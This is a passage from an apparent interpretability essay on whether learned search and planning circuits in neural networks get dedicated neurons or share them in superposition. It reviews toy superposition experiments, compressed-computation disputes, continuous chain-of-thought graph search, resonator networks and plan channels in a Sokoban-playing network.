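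The essay makes predictions that would test this. One concerns the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Programmers usually solve it with dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from the answers to smaller problems. The essay predicts that networks trained on small versions won't rediscover this method and will use heuristics that share only some of its features. It predicts the same for networks trained on mazes and chess. It also predicts that a language model uses different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, although one search algorithm would work for both. If so, each circuit is active only on inputs about its own game, which makes sharing neurons much more attractive.

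One commenter disagrees, and expects a network to learn dynamic programming if it has more layers than the largest weight in the problem, and perhaps an approximate version if it has fewer. The commenter also cites experiments in which transformers learned new functions from examples in their input. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, a 12-layer transformer did about as well as a small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. In Akyürek and colleagues', a probe could partly recover the weights of the function from the transformer's activations, and it seemed to work better at later layers. The commenter takes this as a sign that the transformer refines its estimate step by step, but another participant considers the evidence inconclusive.

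A procedure like that would be serial, and it would be active on every input because every input in those experiments poses the same kind of problem. But it repeatedly improves one estimate and doesn't have to generate and compare candidates, so it counts as search only in the broad sense. Such a network also has few unrelated circuits that could share neurons with the procedure. Constant activity is most plausible in networks trained on a single task, such as solving mazes, whereas pressure to share neurons is probably greatest in networks that have to do many unrelated tasks.

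## Small trained networks: when training shares neurons

The capacity formulas favour giving an always-active search its own neurons, but training sets a network's weights only by following the slope of a loss function, so it may not produce that arrangement. Researchers can study what training does produce in toy tasks, where they know exactly which functions the network has to compute and can read every weight. None of the tasks below involves a search, but they show how neuron sharing depends on how often a feature is active, how important it is, the loss function and the network's depth.

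### Frequent features get more room

Elhage and colleagues first studied storage, training networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The loss weighted the squared error on each feature by the feature's importance. In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features into five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were active on every input, the network gave the five most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions. The overlaps began among the less important features and gradually reached the most important ones.

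The earlier example of two features in one dimension shows how importance and sparsity interact. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and their importances are 1 and I. Sharing the dimension causes errors only when both are active, so its expected loss is p²(1 + I). The expected loss is pI if the second feature is dropped and p if the first is dropped. At p = 0.2, sharing has the lowest loss when I is between 0.25 and 4. Below that range it is better to drop the second feature, and above it, the first. At p = 0.05 the range widens to between 1/19 and 19, and at p = 0.5 it disappears. Elhage and colleagues varied I from 0.1 to 10 and p from 0.01 to 1. Their exact boundaries differ from these because their features took values between 0 and 1.

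Both features in that experiment were equally frequent. Another experiment varied the frequency of only one feature, which makes it the closest to the case of an always-active circuit. Five features, each active on 5% of inputs, had to share two dimensions, and the best networks arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the network dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. These arrangements were hard to find by training, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The result therefore describes the best solutions they found, which a single training run may not reach.

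Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat such results as the allocation of a limited budget. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it effectively has to itself. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, Shi and colleagues write it as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2. Each corner of the regular pentagon has 2/5, so the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The loss is lowest when giving any feature a little more capacity would reduce the loss no more than taking that capacity from another feature would increase it. The most valuable features can then have a full dimension each and the least valuable none, while those in between share dimensions.

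By this reasoning, a frequent feature should get more capacity than a rare one. If two features are equally important, dropping one that is active on every input raises the average loss 100 times as much as dropping one that is active on 1% of inputs. The frequent feature also interferes with its neighbours more often, so keeping them apart reduces the loss more.

How a network arranges features also depends on which ones are active together. Elhage and colleagues found that networks gave perpendicular directions to features that tended to occur together, if there was room, and opposite directions to features that never did. In a larger network with two groups of features, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular even though the network as a whole was in superposition. The parts of a search would often be active together, so this would favour giving them nearly perpendicular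 directions, even if they shared neurons with the rest of the network. But all of these results are about storing values, and a network can store far more values than it can compute.

### Protecting one feature at another's expense

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of input features. When the features were dense, each neuron computed only one feature's absolute value. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons used for the most important features tended not to be shared, while a minority of the other neurons were each used for many features.

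Each feature in this experiment had 0.8 times the importance of the one before it, so the 41st counted only about 1/7,500 as much as the first. The extra features that the network represented by sharing neurons therefore contributed very little to the loss. Elhage and colleagues also point out that losses at different sparsities aren't comparable, because changing the sparsity changes the task. For both reasons, the experiment doesn't measure how much the network gains from sharing neurons.

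The networks sometimes divided a neuron unequally between features. In one example, a neuron receives 2a − b/2, where a and b are features. The network multiplies the neuron's output by 1/2 for its estimate of |a| and by 2 for its estimate of |b|.

- If a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron outputs 2. This adds the correct 1 to the estimate of |a|, but also a false 4 to the estimate of |b|.
- If a = 0 and b = −1, the neuron outputs 1/2. This adds the correct 1 to the estimate of |b| and only a false 1/4 to the estimate of |a|.

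A second neuron removes the false 4 by subtracting a large amount from the estimate of |b| whenever a is positive, and a final ReLU turns the negative result into 0. The network computes |a| with almost no interference, but it loses the true value of |b| whenever a is positive.

An always-active circuit could in principle share neurons in this way and remain accurate, but the other circuits would make more errors. If a had a new value on every input and was positive half of the time, the network would lose b on half of the inputs where b was needed. Sharing neurons this way makes sense only when the protected feature is rarely active or the other feature hardly matters.

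### The dispute over compressed computation

Later experiments tested whether a network gains anything by sharing neurons among equally important functions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLUs of 100 sparse inputs, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate components.

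One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so a network that doesn't share neurons can compute the ReLUs of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. Active inputs are between −1 and 1. Ignoring one adds no loss when it is negative and a loss of x² when it is positive, which averages 1/6. Computing half of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest therefore gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it compressed computation.

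The network's residual connection turned out to matter because it slightly mixed the inputs. Each input had a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the residual connection carried the inputs straight to the output, where the neurons' results were added. The target was x + ReLU(x), so the residual connection was supposed to supply the x and the neurons the ReLU. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so each output also picked up small traces of the other 99 inputs.

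Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that this changes the neurons' task. To match the target, the neurons have to produce the ReLUs and also cancel the traces. The task is mathematically the same as training a plain one-layer network on

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. Bhagat and colleagues could then change M and keep everything else the same. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the loss of 0.083 on sparse inputs. With random matrices in place of the original M, it did beat it, and the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss immediately went back to 0.083. This rules out the possibility that the mixing had only helped training find a good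 solution that would also work on the clean task.

The trained weights were also evidence that the network relied on M. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions that M amplifies most, and Bhagat and colleagues beat the simple baseline with weights derived from M alone. These hand-built weights didn't match the trained network's loss, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs without error bars. The tests with M set to zero are still strong evidence against computation in superposition, which should have kept its advantage without M.

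An observer who looked only at the weights could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the network trained with mixing shared computation, because several neurons contributed to each output and all 100 inputs got a similar response of about 70% of the correct size. Anyone who finds a search spread over many neurons would similarly need to show that the other functions in those neurons work better than they would without sharing.

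In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time, so about two were active at once. With the usual squared error, the 50 neurons again computed the ReLU for only half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 ReLUs about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also led to this result. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.

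Simple arithmetic suggests why the exponent matters. Suppose one input has the value 1. A network that ignores it makes an error of 1 in a single output. A network that shares neurons might instead make an error of 0.1 in each of 50 other outputs. The squares of those small errors add up to 0.5 and their fourth powers to only 0.005, while the single large error contributes 1 in either case. A higher exponent therefore reduces the penalty for the many small errors that sharing produces, relative to the penalty for one large error.

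In the shared solution, each input connects to a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, with weights of about 0.34, and to all the other neurons with slightly negative weights of about −0.02. An input of 1 therefore turns on the neurons in its codeword and leaves the others at zero. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights recover each input from nearly the same neurons that encode it.

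Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by taking the activations that one input produced in its codeword and placing them on the neurons of another input's codeword. In every pair with codewords of equal length, the second input's output was then the largest. They also built networks from scratch with only three adjustable numbers (the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the output) and compared their losses with the trained network's.

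| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Designed codewords of five neurons, evenly spread, with overlaps minimized | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own codewords | 1.13 |
| Random codewords of five neurons | 1.90 |
| Half the inputs computed exactly, a constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the inputs computed exactly, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random weights | about 56 |

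The gap between 1.90 and 28 is good evidence for the mechanism, since even random codewords capture most of the benefit. The unexplained part is fairly small. The weights inside a codeword vary, partly because neurons that belong to more codewords have lower weights, and no designed network has matched the trained one exactly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that nearly the same details remain unexplained in Gibson's trained network for marking a few chosen tokens.

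The codewords resemble the random sets of neurons in Hänni and colleagues' constructions, but the trained network has only one layer and no error correction. Its outputs are too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking every output reduces the false signals in those that should be zero. If five such layers ran in sequence without rescaling, a value of 1 would come out as 0.81⁵, or about 0.35. Later layers could scale it back up, but they would scale up the false signals too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the dispute as being about the kind of readout a trained network maintains, and treats this network's readout as linear. A linear readout has no threshold to remove small errors before the next step.

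It is unclear which of these outcomes to expect in a large model. Elhage and colleagues' networks learned to share neurons when trained on squared error, possibly because they had a final ReLU and biases to cut off small false signals, features the later networks lacked. Language models usually train on yet another loss, cross-entropy. In a larger version of the fourth-power experiment, with 500 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the network also spread its error evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether it used the same codewords.

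### Dense circuits in a single layer

Training sometimes spreads a function across many neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal-AND task, in which one layer has to make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. Most networks had 100 inputs, three active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each input arrived separately and each pair had its own output, so only the neurons in the middle were scarce.

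Each neuron in the trained networks used only two weight values, one positive and one negative, distributed among the inputs with no visible pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, each neuron falls into one of four groups, according to the signs of its weights on those inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the groups have these outputs.

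| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces it. Each pair of inputs divides the same neurons into four groups differently, so every neuron contributes to every output.

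Newgas calculates that the variance of this noise is of order s²/d, with s active inputs and d neurons. By the same estimate, the sparsely connected construction has a variance of order s/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each readout can average over only a few neurons. The dense circuit is therefore more accurate when s is small and d is large.

The networks kept this design even with 4,950 neurons, enough for each pair to have its own. Each pair was active on only about 0.06% of inputs. Spare capacity alone therefore doesn't lead to dedicated neurons, at least when all the functions are equally rare.

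The design depends on sparsity. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, particularly if they had no more neurons than inputs. Some output 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. In others, training left the first layer's random weights as they were and changed only the readout.

Linsefors and Bushnaq predict that when a network computes over several layers, circuits in shared neurons must each use only a small fraction of a layer. These dense circuits don't contradict that prediction, because their networks had only one layer of computation. In Linsefors's preliminary training runs, adding noise to the inputs to simulate errors from earlier layers led to circuits that connected to fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues also cite two-layer networks trained on ANDs by Adler and colleagues (2025), where the signs of the weights revealed the same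 kind of output codes as in Adler and Shavit's construction. If these results hold up, depth would push training towards sparser sharing. A search needs depth, so the dense circuits are probably a poor model for it.

Some tasks allow even stronger compression, like that of the two neurons with cancelling scores in the name-matching task. But those neurons output only whether a pair matches, not which person it was, so a later layer couldn't look up that person's sport. The method with overlapping groups of neurons does preserve the identity. A search could use the stronger compression for a yes-or-no check, such as whether a move is legal, but extending the chosen candidate requires a method that preserves its identity.

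### Holding values over several steps

A search also has to keep some results until a later step uses them. Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a simple case of this, described by Shi and colleagues. A recurrent network receives sparse inputs at every time step and has to output each one after a fixed delay. With a delay of 2, it outputs at step 10 what it received at step 8, so it has to store three sets of inputs at once and distinguish them by age.

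Much of the analysis used networks with a state of only two dimensions. These networks tended either to keep a feature for the whole delay or to drop it completely. The number of features they kept fell quickly as the delay grew.

| Delay | Features kept | Ages to store for each | Total values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It stays between four and six, so a delayed feature takes up about as much room as several features without a delay. With no delay, the five features form the same pentagon as in the storage experiments.

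The networks separate old values from new ones by rotating each stored value to a new direction at every step. Until a value is due to be output, it points away from the readout direction, so the output's ReLU sets its contribution to zero. The rotation brings it into line with the readout direction at the step when it is due. Networks with a ReLU in the recurrent step can also erase values too old to be needed.

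This arrangement also relies on sparsity. Sharma and colleagues split the loss of linear recurrent networks into several parts. If each input is active with probability p, the interference from single values of the wrong age is proportional to p, and the interference between pairs of such values is proportional to p². For an input that is active 1% of the time, the interference between pairs is almost negligible. An input with a new value at every step gets no such reduction, and the state always contains a value of every age.

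A search that keeps candidates or scores for several steps would face the same constraints, so it should take up less room if it uses results soon after computing them. The exact numbers don't carry over to larger networks, because two dimensions have room for only a few distinct directions and a wide layer has room for far more. Only about 8% to 54% of the trained models had the arrangements described here, depending on the setting. The networks also only had to remember their inputs, not compute anything from them.

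### Adding a function that is always active

None of the experiments on computation combined a function needed on every input with functions needed only rarely. The shared code that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found gives some idea of what would happen. Suppose their network had to compute one more ReLU, for an input with a new value every time. If this input had a codeword of five neurons, and each of those also belonged to about 11 other codewords, up to 55 of the 100 sparse inputs would share a neuron with it. Each existing input disturbs another that shares its neurons only 2% of the time, but the new input would do so every time, adding false activity when it was positive and suppressing correct activity when it was negative.

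The new ReLU would be exact if it had its own neuron, and the other 100 would still have 49 neurons. Training with squared error should lead to the same result for a different reason. That network handles only some of its inputs, and ignoring the new one would add 50 times as much to the loss as ignoring one that is active 2% of the time. Both losses therefore seem to favour a dedicated neuron, which agrees with the pentagon experiment, where the more frequent feature gained space.

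This is a prediction about a single ReLU. A search would have many active values, which could disrupt how the other circuits share neurons. Newgas's networks worked well with three active inputs out of 100 but began to fail at about ten. A search that added ten changing values to every input would bring such a network to the point where it begins to fail, unless training kept those values away from the shared neurons.

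Researchers could easily run the experiment by making one target function active on every input, leaving the others sparse and counting how many of the others used the same neurons. They would learn little about a search, though, unless the network had at least two layers of computation in shared neurons and the always-active function took several steps.

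## Holding many candidate paths in one vector

A search can also save space by storing several candidates in one activation vector, whether or not its computations share neurons. Researchers have studied this most closely in language models that reason without writing out their steps. A model normally writes its chain of thought as tokens, each of which commits it to one option. In a continuous chain of thought, the model instead feeds its final activation vector back in as the next input, and that vector can be a weighted sum of several options. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut for training models to reason this way.

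### A breadth-first search in two layers

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with only two layers can use such vectors to search a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The input lists the edges, a starting node and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination is reachable from the start, and the network has to identify it.

A breadth-first search finds every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. In the construction, each thought vector contains all the nodes found so far. If V꜀ is the set of nodes within c steps of the start and uᵥ is the direction of node v, thought number c is

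t꜀ = (1/√|V꜀|) × Σ uᵥ, summed over every v in V꜀.

The network computes the next thought as follows.

1. A special token follows each edge in the input. The first layer copies the edge's source and target onto this token, in separate parts of its vector.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the edges whose source it contains and adds their targets to itself.
3. Attention never gives an edge a weight of exactly zero, so traces of other nodes leak in. A filter sets every node below a small threshold to 0 and all the others to 1, and the network rescales the result to length 1.

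An example graph has six nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, C→B, C→D, D→E and F→D. The search starts at A, and the possible destinations are E and F.

| Thought | Newly followed edges | Nodes in the thought | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A | 1 |
| 1 | A→B, A→C | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | C→B, C→D | A, B, C, D | 0.50 |
| 3 | D→E | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |

The network then compares the last thought with both destinations. E has a weight of 0.45 and F has 0, so the network answers E. A model that writes out its steps would have to choose between B and C at the start, and B is a dead end.

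The number of thoughts needed is at most the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps needed to get from one node to another it can reach. In a graph of 100 nodes, that is at most 99. The best known method using written chains of thought and a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes, or about 10,000 here. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better method exists, so written chains of thought have not been proven to need more steps.

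The vector holds the nodes the search has found but not the routes to them, so thought 3 doesn't record that the way to E goes through C and D. This question can be answered without the route, but a planner would need it to choose its first move. The network could work backwards through the earlier thoughts, since attention can still reach them, but the construction doesn't include this. It also doesn't score candidates along the way, because every node found has the same weight.

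Zhu and colleagues use "superposition" more loosely than the rest of the literature on shared neurons, to mean any sum of candidates. Their node directions are all perpendicular, so the candidates don't interfere, but the network has to be at least as wide as its vocabulary. They suggest that nearly perpendicular directions in a smaller space would also work.

We can roughly estimate how many nodes a thought can hold before noise hides them. In a thought with K nodes, each has a weight of 1/√K. Random directions in d dimensions overlap slightly, so an absent node still gives a false reading of about 1/√d. With 768 dimensions, this noise is about 0.04. Each node in a 25-node thought has a weight of 0.2, which is easy to tell from noise, but with several hundred nodes the weight and the noise would be about equal.

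The filter has one neuron for every token in the vocabulary, and the network does nothing except this search, so the computation isn't compressed. The filter does resemble the error correction that Hänni and colleagues use for Boolean circuits, since each node is either in the set or not.

### How training produces the superposed frontier

Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks from scratch on logic puzzles that amount to graph searches of three or four steps, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The networks solved nearly all the puzzles with continuous thoughts, and about 75% with either written chains of thought or no chain of thought. A 12-layer network with written chains solved 83%.

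The trained networks worked much like the construction, but they didn't treat all nodes equally. At the fourth step, edges from nodes not yet reached received an average attention score of 0.12. Edges from the frontier, the most recently reached nodes, received 0.61, and those on the correct path received 2.23. Training only on correct paths may not explain this preference, because the networks developed a similar one, and reached the same accuracy, when Zhu and colleagues trained each thought to predict a randomly chosen frontier node.

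It is puzzling that a network shown one path per puzzle learns to keep the others. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a simplified model of the second layer, in which one number, μ, sets how strongly a thought attends to edges whose source it contains. At each step,

new weight of a node = its old weight + μ × the total weight of the nodes that point to it.

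With μ = 1 and no filter, the weights after three steps on the example graph are 1 for A, 6 for B, 3 for C, 3 for D and 1 for E. The dead end B has six times the weight of the destination E because both A and C point to B. A network that relied too heavily on these weights would choose B.

In the simplified model, training changes μ at a rate proportional to

d* − F(μ).

Here d* is the number of nodes in the current thought that point to the correct next node. F(μ) is the average of this count over all the nodes the network might predict, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Raising μ shifts probability toward nodes with many incoming edges, which raises F(μ), so μ stops growing when F(μ) reaches d*.

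In the example, suppose thought 1 contains A, B and C, and the correct next node is D. One of those three nodes points to D, and two point to B. The formula then gives a balance at μ ≈ 0.65, where the network assigns 33% probability to B and 13% to D. If μ grew without limit, B would get all the probability and the correct path would disappear. Because μ stays finite, D remains in the mixture and the search can continue from it. μ does grow without limit if the correct node has the most incoming edges.

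A trained two-layer network solved 96.2% of test puzzles, and the corresponding difference in its attention first grew and then levelled off, as predicted. The network also extended the frontier for a third and fourth thought at a stage when training had required only two. The theory assumes the copying in the first layer and replaces softmax attention with a linear version, so it explains only part of the learning.

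### Whether larger models explore in parallel

These networks were trained only on graph puzzles. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether models trained on ordinary text also hold several candidates in one vector, and mostly found that they don't.

The first method tested was Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training. Instead of choosing one token, the model takes as its next input an average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, replacing this average with its most probable token made almost no difference, and the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. One reason is that the typical average was already close to a single token, about as uncertain as a 96-to-4 split between two tokens, and the uncertain cases often concerned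 punctuation or prepositions.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested stronger mixtures by giving another model, Pythia-1B, equal blends of random tokens. Its predictions still became concentrated on a few tokens in the last layers, while those of a randomly initialized copy stayed spread out. This concentration emerged gradually during training, which suggests that training a model to predict the next token makes it settle on a single token.

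They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other pretrained models with Coconut on the same kind of logic puzzle. GPT-2 solved 99.0% of the puzzles both with and without its continuous thoughts, and no model's accuracy fell by more than one percentage point without them. The final answer already dominated the first thought, so the models apparently found it in a single pass and then copied it into the later thoughts. This contradicts the earlier claim that fine-tuned Coconut models perform breadth-first search. The models could still be searching within their layers during that single pass, because the experiments didn't test for this.

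Small networks trained from scratch behaved differently, in agreement with Zhu and colleagues. The networks' thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node but kept substantial weight on its wrong neighbours. Removing the thoughts reduced a two-layer network's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the removal probably disrupted the network's output as well as its search. The content of the thoughts is therefore better evidence of parallel exploration than the drop in accuracy.

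The width of these networks also mattered. In one test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues kept the number of parameters at about 15 million while making the networks deeper and narrower.

| Layers | Width | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The narrowest network gained almost nothing from its thoughts. Depth varied along with width in this comparison, but networks with 64 dimensions or fewer never exceeded 68.3% at any depth from 2 to 12 layers. The puzzles used only 40 different tokens, so a network with 768 dimensions had more than enough to give each node a direction perpendicular to all the others. Even the successful networks may therefore have summed candidates whose directions did not overlap.

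*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports a more positive result for language models trained on arithmetic problems with several alternative solutions. On average, the evidence in their thoughts was spread over three to four solution paths, and most examples passed the paper's threshold for parallel reasoning. This measures how many solutions the thoughts resemble, but not whether the model needs them all. Different solutions to one problem may also share intermediate results. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test this training method, so their negative findings may not apply to it.

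Parallel thoughts have drawbacks even where they work. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Xu and Sato (2025) found that written chains of thought remain better when a model must approximate a complex solution by random sampling. The survey also cites a proof that high certainty helps a latent reasoner carry out steps precisely but makes it explore less.

### Resonator networks

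An older design goes further than the graph searches by holding many more candidates than its vectors have dimensions. In *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020) use vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1 and combine them by multiplying entry by entry. Multiplying by the same vector again undoes this. For example, (+1, −1, −1, +1) times (−1, −1, +1, +1) is (−1, +1, −1, +1), and multiplying that by the second vector restores the first.

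Suppose someone multiplies three vectors x, y and z, each from its own list of 100, and reveals only the product s. Finding the three factors means searching a million combinations. A resonator network starts with a guess for each factor that is the sum of all 100 possibilities, reduced to +1s and −1s. It then updates the guesses repeatedly. For x, the rule is

x̂ ← sign(X Xᵀ (s ⊙ ŷ ⊙ ẑ)),

where ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry and the columns of X are the possible vectors for x.

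Multiplying s by the guesses for y and z removes those factors, as far as the guesses are right. The network compares the result with every possible x and forms a new guess that gives better matches more weight. At the start, multiplying by the guesses for y and z tests 10,000 pairs at once, so the result is very noisy. A slight improvement in one guess reduces the noise in the others. The guesses usually fluctuate for a while before converging together on the answer.

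Frady and colleagues use this to find a leaf in a tree. They store the whole tree in one vector and use five guesses, one per level, each of which can be left, right or stop. The network searches all 243 combinations together and settles on the path to the leaf.

In *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*, Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019) measured the method's capacity, which they define as the largest number of combinations it can search while identifying at least 99% of the factors, in at most 0.1% as many updates as there are combinations. In simulations, capacity grew with the square of the vectors' length and was about 100 times that of six other methods that also search with weighted sums. With vectors of length 1,500 and 40 possibilities for each of three factors, the resonator network solved all 5,000 problems, while the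 other methods it was timed against solved about 70%.

Nobody has proved that the resonator network must settle. Kent and colleagues observed three kinds of behaviour as the number of combinations increased. Well below capacity, nearly every run reached the correct answer. Beyond capacity, more and more runs wandered without settling, although those that settled were still right. With even more combinations, the network settled again, but on wrong answers. The other methods always settle, often on a wrong answer, whereas most of the resonator network's failures can be detected because it doesn't settle, until the problem becomes very large.

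The three-factor network again saves neurons by holding many candidates at once, searching 64,000 combinations with 4,500 neurons. But each factor has its own 1,500 neurons, used only for that factor. The sparse constructions require idle neurons that another circuit can use, and this network has none because every neuron is +1 or −1 at every update.

A multi-step search can therefore keep its candidates in superposition while dedicated neurons extend and compare them. If other circuits used the same neurons, following 25 nodes at once would still save steps, but every extra node would add to the interference.

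## Networks trained on games and mazes: where planning was found

The best-understood examples of learned planning come from networks trained on one game or puzzle. In several of these networks, researchers have traced plans to particular channels, attention heads or neurons, which often seem specialised. But a network trained on only one task may face little pressure to share neurons, so these findings are weaker evidence for dedicated capacity than they first appear.

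### A plan in the channels of a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced a recurrent network for such problems, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). They gave it no search procedure and trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good play. The network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

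The version later researchers studied has three layers and runs through them three times per move, which allows nine serial steps of computation. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The network applies the same weights at every square, so a channel is like one neuron repeated across the board.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Probes given only the network's 32 values at a square did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the values at neighbouring squares improved the predictions only slightly, so the network stores its plan square by square.

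Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan affects play by building levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and its direction for the correct move at the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the network then took the long route, and how often it did when they added random directions instead.

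| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the plan, but it doesn't show whether the plan is stored in particular channels. Each probe is a weighted sum of all 32 channels in a layer, so it would work just as well if the plan lay along directions that overlapped with those carrying other information.

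In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) directly inspected all 96 channels in a DRC network of the same design and sorted them by hand.

| Group | Channels | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | the same for the agent |
| Combined paths | 29 | planned moves in two or more directions |
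| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | no clear pattern |

The first three groups are the path channels, which make up 59 of the 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. Long-term planning therefore depends mainly on the path channels.

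### How the network builds a plan

The weights between these channels show how the network extends a plan and chooses between routes.

1. The input weights activate path channels on squares near the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Sets of weights called extension kernels pass the activation from square to square. Some extend a path forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation to a channel for another direction, so the path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
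3. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This weakens a blocked path and allows an alternative to develop from an earlier square.
4. Where several directions compete on one square, their short-term channels suppress one another until the strongest wins. Separate long-term channels hold moves for later, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions.
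5. The next-action channels extract the move at the agent's square and pass it to the output.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by changing the network. Removing the weights between two competing directions left both routes active. When they made the negative values at obstacles positive, the neighbouring part of the plan survived in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones.

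The path channels hold the candidates, and the kernels do most of the extending and comparing. The criterion for choosing between them is harder to isolate. The strength of a path's activation acts partly as a score, but the network prefers short routes because a shorter path usually connects first. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started two paths so that each had two squares left before reaching the target, and the network chose the 13-square path over the 7-square one. No channel seems to hold a separate target of the kind NicholasKees and janus thought likely.

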